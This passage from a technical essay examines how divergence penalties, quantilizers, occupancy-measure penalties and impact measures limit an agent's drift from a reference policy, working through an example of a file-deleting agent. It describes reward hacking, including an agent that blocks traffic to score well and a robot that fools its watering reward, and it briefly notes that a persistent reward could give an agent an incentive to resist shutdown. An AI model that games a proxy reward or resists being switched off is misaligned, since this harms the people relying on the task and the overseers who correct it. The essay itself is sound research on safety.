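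The reverse doesn't hold, as the retrained agent shows. Its divergence is 1.40 nats, yet the likelihood ratio of a run depends on how many files it deletes. A run with no deletions becomes 0.41 times as likely, and each deletion multiplies that ratio by ten, so a run with one deletion becomes 4.1 times as likely and a run with two about 41 times. The chance of losing two or more files rises from 0.47% to 26%, a factor of 56.

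To guarantee the 4.1 limit by capping the ratio equally at all 1,000 choices, developers would have to set the cap at 1.0014. The probability of deletion could then rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.00010014.

The average number of deletions is easier to control. The original policy deletes 0.1 files per run on average, and no policy within 1.40 nats of it can average more than one. This follows from the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the reward is the number of deletions, that policy multiplies the odds of deletion by the same factor at every choice. The retrained agent does this, so it already deletes as many files on average as its divergence allows.

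Pinsker's inequality alone would give a far weaker result. A run can delete up to 1,000 files, so a change of 84 percentage points could add up to 840 deletions. The tighter limit relies on how quickly large losses become improbable under the original agent. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for light-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. When the reference distribution is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average, and the change in the average shrinks to zero as the divergence does. They also prove that when the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, no KL limit above zero bounds the average.

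### The expected cost of a quantilizer

A quantilizer never makes an output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, where q is now the fraction of outputs it keeps. Let c(y) be the harm done by output y, which can be zero but not negative. Then

E_π_q[c] = Σ_y π_q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ_y ( π₀(y)/q ) c(y) = (1/q) · E_π₀[c]

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times its reference's. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor was a fellow, announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives two examples. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times its reference's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The bound holds even if developers haven't specified the harm function c, which is useful when they can't list every kind of harm.

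The limit on likelihood ratios is also necessary. If a policy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm from anything that only this output causes rises by a factor of more than 1/q. A policy with a small KL divergence can do far worse. If it raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 13%, the expected harm from that disaster rises by a factor of about 130,000.

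Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when unmeasured effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose a reference policy produces one output that does 100 units of harm and another that does 100 units of good, each with probability 0.01. Its average net harm is zero, so a bound of 100 times that average is also zero. But a 0.01-quantilizer whose reward favours the harmful output will choose it every time. The bound therefore has to count harms without subtracting benefits. Carey's version allows unmeasured benefit up to a limit, and the guarantee weakens as that limit rises.

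The bound also depends on whether the quantilizer selects single choices or whole runs. A 0.1-quantilizer that favours deletion at each choice behaves just like the retrained agent. One that ranks whole runs by the number of files deleted keeps all the original agent's runs with deletions and fills the rest of the top tenth with runs without deletions.

| Result of a 1,000-choice run | Original agent | 0.1-quantilizer at each choice | 0.1-quantilizer over whole runs |
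|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of deletions | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one deletion | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| Two or more deletions | 0.47% | 26% | 4.7% |
| A particular file and its only backup both deleted | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

Quantilizing whole runs keeps every figure within ten times its original value. Quantilizing each choice separately keeps the average number of deletions within that limit, because the average is a sum over separate choices. The harm in the backup case can exceed the limit, because it requires two deletions and their likelihood ratios multiply to 100. With two backups, the factor would be 1,000. MIRI reports that Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

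Carey's experiments suggest that the bound is only a rough guide to performance. He trained quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks and gave them a flawed reward. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent gamed the reward and did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure. But compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and in video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. They did substantially better only in a hopping task, and only at the strictest setting, q = 0.01. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximate a true quantilizer and learn from samples of the reference policy, which the proof doesn't account for.

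### Longer runs and the trust-region bound

When one action affects later situations, the difference between two policies can grow faster than the number of steps. The theory behind *Trust Region Policy Optimization* measures this growth. It discounts a reward t steps ahead by a factor γᵗ, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. With J for the expected discounted reward, the main theorem is

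J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − ( 4εγ / (1 − γ)² ) · α²

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation, and ε is the largest absolute value of any action's advantage. L estimates the new policy's reward by applying its action probabilities to the situations the old policy visits. The new policy will visit different situations, and the last term allows for the resulting error.

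The square in the denominator comes from adding up the error over time. In any situation, two policies at distance α can share the same random draw and choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. After t steps, the chance that their runs have separated is at most αt. Once they separate, L can misjudge the reward of a step by up to 4αε. The total error is therefore at most

Σ_t γᵗ · αt · 4αε = ( 4εγ / (1 − γ)² ) · α²

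For an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, γ is 0.999 and the coefficient is about 4 million times ε. If the file-cleaning agent loses one point for each permanent deletion, ε is about 1 and α is 0.0009, which makes the last term about 3.2. L already includes the 0.9 deletions that retraining adds, so the theorem allows up to 4.1 extra deletions in total. The true number is 0.9, because one deletion doesn't affect the next choice.

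The paper then replaces α² with the KL divergence, which is never smaller than α². With the original policy as the first argument, the divergence is 0.00067 nats per choice, and the last term becomes about 2,700 deletions. That is more than the number of files the agent handles within the horizon, so the bound guarantees nothing. Pinsker's inequality, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses when it restates the theory for language models, would only halve this term.

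*Trust Region Policy Optimization* acknowledges that the theoretical coefficient would make updates very small. Later work supplied a guarantee for the practical algorithm, which limits only the average KL divergence. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that if the average KL divergence is at most δ, then the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2). On this basis, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) limits how much reward a single update can lose:

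J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε′ / (1 − γ)²

where ε′ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any situation, ignoring its sign. The proof relies on the update never looking worse than the old policy according to the algorithm's own estimate. It therefore protects only the reward used in training. If the file-cleaning agent earns its reward for freeing space, the guarantee doesn't prevent an update that frees more space by deleting files people need.

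### Compounding errors in imitation

Researchers found the same dependence on the horizon when they trained policies to imitate experts. Let ε now be the probability that an imitator chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert reaches, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

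J(π) ≤ J(π_expert) + T²ε

where J is now the expected total cost. One mistake can lead to a situation that the expert never demonstrated, and the imitator may then do badly for the rest of the run. Suppose a simulated car makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and can't return to the road afterwards. Over 100 steps, it spends about 5 of them off the road on average, while the bound allows 10. Had each mistake cost only one step, the average would have been 0.1.

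Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that the growth can be linear when recovery is possible. They measure ε in the situations that the imitator itself reaches and define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π_expert) + uTε

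The DAgger algorithm lets the imitator act, records what the expert would do in the situations the imitator reached, and adds those records to the training data. For the file-cleaning agent, u is 1 as long as a deletion loses only one file and doesn't affect the other choices. If the agent deletes the settings that list the folders to avoid, u could approach 1,000.

The quadratic bound turned out to be partly a result of how researchers measured error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which rewards giving high probability to the expert's actions, and compared whole trajectories instead of single steps. If a run's total payoff lies between 0 and R, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall is at most proportional to

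R · ln(number of candidate policies) / (number of demonstrations)

The shortfall does not depend directly on the length of the run, but if R grows in proportion to the length, so does the shortfall. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance did not worsen as runs got longer.

This result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that each candidate apply the same rule at every step. When the policy for each step is learned separately, the extra factor of T returns. Foster and colleagues also prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in some problems where the expert acts randomly and payoffs grow with the length of the run.

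### What the bounds assume

The trajectory sum has no term for the environment because both policies face the same one. If the environment also changes, the sum gains a term for the divergence between the old and new environments, which can be infinite. For example, the original agent might have been tested with an archive that kept files forever, while the retrained agent's archive erases them after 30 days. Even if the two policies were identical, the original tests would not have detected these deletions.

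Developers also need the divergence for the whole run and for every situation that can arise in it. One appearance of the filename trigger described earlier would raise a run's total from 1.40 to about 10.6 nats, but test runs without the trigger would still give an estimate of 1.40. Cohen and colleagues avoid relying on typical inputs by defining a run's divergence as the largest value that any sequence of observations could produce, but nobody can check every sequence for a large language model.

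A limit on probabilities becomes a limit on expected harm only if the possible harm is bounded or, for KL divergence, light-tailed under the reference. If a disk holds 1,000 files, at most 1,000 can be deleted, but that doesn't limit the harm from losing the only copy of a hospital's patient records.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the bounds only compare one policy with another. If the original agent permanently deleted 10% of files, an exact copy would have zero divergence from it and would also delete about 100 files per run.

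## Where similar behaviour leads to different outcomes

The bounds in the previous section assume that developers measure divergence over the whole run, that extreme outcomes are bounded or very rare, that "close" policies assign similar probabilities to the same actions, and that both policies act in the same environment. When one of these assumptions fails, two policies that look alike can have very different effects.

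### Small differences over a long task

Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes to show how small differences can build up. An agent monitors blood glucose and decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy reward used in training puts the cost of insulin first. The reference policy, or base policy, imitates a conventional controller that the simulator's designers tuned.

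One policy trained on the proxy typically gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so their action probabilities were close. But the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

Suppose, for example, that each dose varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the new policy lowers the average dose by 0.1 units. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the patient has received 100 units less on average, while the standard deviation of the total is about 32 units. The divergence for the whole run is 5 nats, well past the 2 nats at which the bound from Pinsker's inequality becomes trivial. The inequality still holds, but a developer who applied it to the divergence for one step would badly underestimate how much the whole runs differ.

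### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π [ Σ_t γᵗ · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. As in the trust-region bound, γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes all the values sum to 1. The policy's average discounted reward is then

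J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

with the sum running over all situations and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the reward function R is.

How much this comparison reveals depends on what counts as a situation. If the file-cleaning agent's situation is only the next file on its list, the occupancy measures of the two versions differ by 0.0014 nats, the same as for a single choice. If the situation also includes how many files are already gone, the comparison captures the damage. With all 1,000 steps weighted equally, the disk has already lost a file in 4.8% of the original agent's steps and 37% of the retrained agent's. That difference alone amounts to 0.49 nats.

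### A guarantee for the true reward

Suppose the proxy reward R̃ has a correlation of r with the true reward R across the situations and actions that the base policy π₀ visits. Let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the two rewards' standard deviations there. The main theorem in Laidlaw and colleagues' paper is

[ J(π, R) − J(π₀, R) ] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [ J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃) ] / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) }

where χ² = Σ ( μ_π(s, a) − μ_π₀(s, a) )² / μ_π₀(s, a)

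The χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy often does something that the base policy rarely does.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to another occupancy measure can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the gain in proxy reward, and the rest must come from a gain in true reward.

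If r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation, a χ² of 2 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.19 standard deviations. A χ² of 4 guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall by more than 0.25 standard deviations.

The guarantee requires that the new policy never take an action that the base policy never takes in the same situation, since any such action would make χ² infinite. It also doesn't ensure that training can find an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a better policy exists but the right-hand side can never exceed zero. Developers who lack the true reward can only estimate r.

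### Why averaging over steps fails

A second theorem in the paper shows that penalties on action probabilities can't offer a similar guarantee. The theorem covers KL divergence, χ² divergence and many related measures, averaged over the steps of a run, and the penalty can be any increasing function of that average. For every such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the base policy on proxy reward minus penalty but earns less true reward.

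The construction uses an action that permanently moves the agent from a good situation to a bad one. The proxy reward is wrongly higher in the bad situation, but it matches the true reward often enough elsewhere that their overall correlation is r. The harmful policy takes this action twice as often as the base policy.

Suppose an agent operates a machine for 1,000 steps, and its chance of breaking the machine at each step rises from 0.001 to 0.002. The share of the run spent with a broken machine rises from 37% to 57%, but the divergence at each step before the break is only 0.0004 nats. If the run is ten times as long and both probabilities are a tenth as large, the shares stay the same but the divergence per step falls to 0.00004 nats. A long enough task can therefore make a penalty on the average divergence negligible, however heavily developers weight it.

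The total divergence stays at about 0.17 nats in both versions, so the bounds on whole runs still apply. The theorem is an argument against averaging divergence over steps, and it supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to count the total.

For a chatbot that gives single replies, comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. The policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive, so their probabilities cancel when we divide one occupancy measure by the other, leaving only the likelihood ratio of the replies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result for KL divergence when each token counts as a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text, so comparing the texts that two policies reach is equivalent to comparing the token choices that produced them. This equality uses the sum of the per-token divergences, not their average.

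An agent that works on files meets neither condition, because different sequences of actions can leave the disk in the same state and chance events can change the disk. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to diverge as developers train language models on longer conversations and tool use.

### Tests in five environments

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. If it learns to do this perfectly, its output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. They use this output to calculate a penalty.

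They tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, glucose control and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward for the tomato task also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it. In a fifth test, they trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

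| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy penalty, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
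| State occupancy penalty, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy penalty, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The clearest difference was in glucose control. Action penalties prevented the disastrous result of unrestricted training but left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did. The best occupancy penalty recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward.

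The traffic results give weaker support. Without a penalty, the agent stopped a car on the on-ramp and blocked the cars behind it, which kept highway traffic moving fast. Action penalties prevented this, and occupancy penalties that covered only states did no better. The χ² version of the state-only penalty barely improved on the base policy, and the KL version's results varied so much between runs that at least one run must have failed badly. Penalties that covered both states and actions did slightly better than action penalties.

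For the chatbot, χ² divergence worked slightly better than KL divergence and was more reliable. Another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's. It chose the χ²-trained chatbots' answers 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs, but chose one KL-trained chatbot's answers only 12% of the time.

All the figures in the table come from the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true reward. A different strength can give a much worse result. In traffic, the state-action χ² penalty scored −1.15 with a coefficient of 0.00004 but −54.35 with 0.00001, almost as bad as no penalty. Occupancy and χ² penalties generally worked over a wider range of strengths, but developers would still need a way to find that range.

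### When no penalty strength is right

A suitable penalty strength λ may not exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested this with three policies in each of four gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares). The frozen policy had learned in a safe version of the environment without the loophole, the hacking policy from the flawed proxy reward, and the good policy from the true reward. Each policy's score was its proxy reward minus λ times the distance D between its occupancy measure and the frozen policy's.

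For the good policy to score higher than the frozen one, the penalty has to be weak enough:

λ < ( J_good − J_frozen ) / D_good

For it to score higher than a hacking policy that is farther from the frozen one, the penalty has to be strong enough:

λ > ( J_hacking − J_good ) / ( D_hacking − D_good )

Suppose the frozen, good and hacking policies earn proxy rewards of 0, 10 and 30. If the good policy is at distance 2 and the hacking policy at distance 4, the good policy scores highest only if λ is both below 5 and above 10, which is impossible. If the hacking policy were at distance 10, any λ between 2.5 and 5 would work.

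In Box Moving, for example, the agent should push a box upward, but a square at the bottom gives five undeserved points. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes rocks appear more valuable than diamonds. The researchers added randomness to each trained agent's choices in two ways. Under softmax, the agent was more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value. Under ε-greedy, it acted at random with probability 0.05 and otherwise chose the action it rated best. The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which some λ worked.

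| Action rule | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable λ could also differ from run to run, so even 100% doesn't mean that a single setting worked every time.

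This is a serious objection to occupancy penalties as a way to reach the best policy, but a weaker one to their use as a safeguard. Opryshko and colleagues only ranked three existing policies and didn't train with the penalty. Such training might have found a fourth policy that improved on the frozen one without hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem only helps developers avoid doing worse than the base policy, not find the best one.

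The choice of reference probably explains part of the disagreement. In the tomato environment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a base policy that had learned from the true reward and then took a random action 10% of the time, so it was close to a good policy. Opryshko and colleagues' frozen policies had learned in a different version of the environment. If the reference is far from good behaviour, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also prevent the improvement developers want.

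Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a reference policy. When an experience has an unexpected reward, the method forecasts how the agent would behave after learning from it and after ignoring it. It discards the experience if the agent's current estimates show that learning from it would lower the return. In the same gridworlds, agents using this method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the method needs initial data without any hacking, and it can't catch a hack that the agent already estimates to have a higher return.

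### Rare but extreme payoffs

Kwa and colleagues raise a different objection, which concerns KL divergence itself and carries over to occupancy measures. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is what the developers actually value and X is the error. The trouble arises when X is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, which means that for every a > 0,

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Extreme errors are then less rare than under any exponential distribution and, as noted earlier, no KL limit above zero bounds the average reward.

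The proof moves a small amount of probability to very large errors. Take the outcomes where X exceeds a threshold t, and raise their total probability to 10/t. This raises the average by about 10 or more, however large t is. By the approximation α ln(α/q) from the previous section, the divergence is roughly

(10/t) · ln( (10/t) / P(X > t) )

The table compares a heavy tail, P(X > t) = t⁻³, with a light one, P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ.

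| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.7 nats | 1.1 nats | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 nats | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 nats | 0.0003 nats | 100,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the same increase in average reward needs less and less divergence as t grows. Replacing 10 with a larger number makes the average as high as we like, and the divergence still goes to zero. The policy behaves like the reference in almost every run, so the average of V hardly changes if V is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

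The last column shows that χ² divergence avoids this problem. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound used above holds for any error with finite variance, even a heavy-tailed one, but fails when the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite. For example, if P(X > t) = t^(−1.5), moving the same probability produces a χ² of only 0.1 when t is a million.

The result is much more hopeful when errors are light-tailed. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average of V under the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Optimizing the flawed proxy then also produces more of what the developers want.

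The same contrast appears without a KL penalty. Suppose a system picks at random from outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold that keeps rising. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the average of V returns to its ordinary level if the error is heavy-tailed and grows without limit if the error is light-tailed.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with Starling only. The score distributions looked light-tailed, although one plot of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous. The text from the search described earlier scored 2.24 on Starling, compared with an average of 0.33. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the average by only about 0.02, a small gain for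 13.35 nats.

This evidence suggests that catastrophic Goodhart isn't an immediate problem for reward models like these. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the errors of a light-tailed reward model can still depend on V. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why other researchers saw quality fall after optimizing reward models hard. They also note that their theorem shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, and that training may not find them.

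Developers can prevent unlimited rewards with a cap, but the cap may introduce its own errors. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, but a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to stop a loss from growing far beyond the cap.

### Environments that amplify tiny changes

People sometimes call two policies close because their actions differ only slightly in size, as when one robot turns a joint a millionth of a degree farther than another. The bounds on outcomes don't cover this kind of closeness. If two deterministic policies choose even slightly different actions in a given situation, the total variation distance between their action distributions there is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

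Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, examine what happens when the environment magnifies such differences. In a chaotic system, a gap of size δ between two trajectories grows to roughly δ · e^(κt) after t steps, where κ is the Lyapunov exponent. If later costs are discounted by γᵗ and κ is greater than −ln γ, the gap grows faster than the discount shrinks it. The resulting change in total cost may then be proportional to δ^h, where

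h = −ln γ / κ

Since h is less than 1, making the difference between the policies much smaller may reduce its effect only slightly.

This example, adapted from theirs, shows how little the total penalty can fall when the error in the actions shrinks. An agent's position lies between −1 and 1, and the penalty at each step is its distance from 0, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The policy doubles the position at every step, so an agent that starts at exactly 0 stays there and incurs no penalty. Adding 0.000001 to every action takes the agent to the edge in 20 steps, for a total discounted penalty of about 83 out of a possible 100. If the addition is a million times smaller, the agent takes 40 steps to reach the edge, but the total only falls to about 68.

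Wang and colleagues conclude that the return landscape, the graph of expected reward or cost against the policy's weights, can be fractal, meaning jagged at every scale. But it is smooth if there are finitely many situations, as for the file-cleaning agent, or if the run has a fixed length and the environment responds smoothly. Even a smooth landscape can be extremely steep, because a small change in position grows about a million times after 20 doublings.

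*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) uses pendulums to illustrate how the optimization landscape depends on the environment. The landscape is smooth for a single pendulum but fractal for a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. The paper also analyses how a policy's random choices smooth the landscape.

In the doubling example, suppose both policies add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each action. The difference of 0.000001 now produces a total divergence of only 0.0005 nats over 1,000 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability can differ by more than 1.6 percentage points between the two policies. But the noise makes the policies similar by making the original as bad as the other, since it usually drives both agents to the edge within about ten steps.

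Other evidence suggests that trained policies are often less sensitive than this. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that the return landscape for a simulated humanoid looked very noisy when estimated from a few samples but well behaved when estimated from many, so some apparent jaggedness is measurement error.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares fixed sequences of joint movements with policies for controlling simulated walking bodies for between 1 and 20 seconds. For fixed sequences, the optimization landscape became noisier or developed more peaks as the runs got longer, while for policies, the area around the best solution was almost spherical. A likely reason is that a policy can observe a small error and correct it before it grows, which a fixed sequence can't do.

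A policy's sensitivity to weight changes also depends on its training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far random changes can move a policy's weights before half of 64 altered copies fail at the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of the weights during training, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies trained with PPO did, depending on the definition of failure. A limit on weight distance that is safe for one policy may therefore be too loose for another, even on the same task.

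### The same model with live tools

An unchanged model can have new effects when developers connect it to a different environment. Suppose they test the original file-cleaning agent on a simulated disk, where a "delete" command only adds a line to a log. In 1,000 test runs, the agent issues about 100 of these commands. The developers then connect the agent to a real disk without changing its weights or policy, and about 9.5% of runs permanently delete at least one file.

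Every measure of weight change is zero, and so is the divergence between the agent's choices in the test and on the real disk. Only the environment's factors in the trajectory formula have changed. An occupancy measure that includes the condition of the disk would show the difference, but only if the developers collected data on the real disk. The guarantee for the true reward wouldn't apply, because the agent reaches situations that never occurred in the test.

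Live tools can also change what the agent does by giving it inputs that were missing from the test. Suppose that on the real disk, 1% of attempts to archive a file fail with a message that the archive is full, and the agent responds to half of these failures by deleting the file. It then deletes about five files per run instead of 0.1. The agent's policy already included this response, but nobody saw it in the test because the simulated archive never filled up.

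Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds are a small experimental example. Policies trained in the safe versions transferred only imperfectly to the full versions, even though the observations, available actions and rewards had the same format. The environment can change much more when a language model moves from a simulated disk to a real one.

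## Keeping the world near a baseline

When its developers connected the original file-cleaning agent to a real disk, it destroyed files without any change in its weights or policy. To limit the damage to the disk itself, developers can use an impact measure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split this penalty into two parts, a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

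r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent can still make irreversible changes that its task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, but has no reason to break a vase to save a few seconds.

### Three baselines

Researchers use the starting state as one baseline. Another, the inaction baseline, is the state that would have arisen if the agent had done nothing. A third, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have arisen if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing for one step.

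All three baselines discourage an agent from breaking a vase in its path, because the vase is intact in each. They differ when the world changes by itself. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The sushi was uneaten in the starting state, so an agent with that baseline has a reason to take it away from the customer, which researchers call interference. In the other two baselines the customer eats the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by stopping her.

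An agent might be rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt before it falls off and breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase ends up broken, so the agent receives a penalty for every step on which the rescued vase is still whole. If that penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase safe. It scores higher if it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. This behaviour, called offsetting, undoes the good the agent was asked to do. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do this because it counts the rescue as a deviation only once.

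| Baseline | Vase in the agent's path | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase the agent must rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Goes around it | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction from the start | Goes around it | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back to break |
| Inaction for one step | Goes around it | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe |

The starting-state baseline would give the file-cleaning agent a reason to restore drafts that a user throws away during the run. With the first two baselines, the total penalty for a deletion also depends on when it happens. A file deleted at the first step adds to the penalty at all 1,000 steps, while one deleted at the last step adds to it once. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for each deletion is the same whenever it happens.

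### Delayed effects and the open door

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still in the air one step later. From then on, it will break whether or not the agent does anything further, so the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates the future from both the state after the action and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further, and compares the results.

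Rollouts don't solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent receives the penalty then. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. With the inaction baseline it would close the door, because the vase would have survived if it had stayed at home.

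Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but here people want it. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting an agent undo changes it made on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of achieving the goal, such as the vase staying intact. Developers could use a causal diagram of the task to mark everything that follows from the goal and forbid the agent to reverse it. This works only for tasks with a distinct end point.

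An alternative is to keep the inaction baseline and continue to reward the agent for as long as its task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other side effects, and that the ongoing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. A stepwise penalty therefore wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling the coffee while driving. For each task like this, developers have to design a safer default, such as following the road.

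### Measuring lost options

The simplest deviation measure counts how many things differ from the baseline. It can treat a box that the agent has pushed aside like a box stuck permanently in a corner. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper instead starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max_π E[ γ_r^N ]

N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ_r is 1, R is the probability that the best policy ever reaches y.

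One could then define deviation as 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability averages over all possible states x:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains don't count.

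A disk with three files, each in use, archived or permanently deleted, has 27 possible states. With γ_r = 1, archiving a file does not increase the measure, because archiving is reversible. One permanent deletion leaves only 9 states reachable, so the measure is 18/27, or 0.67. It rises to 0.89 after two deletions and 0.96 after three.

Larger losses now receive a larger penalty, but each deletion adds only a third as much as the one before. On a disk with 1,000 files, the measure would exceed 0.99 after five deletions, and the agent would have little reason to protect the rest. This happens because the measure weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback.

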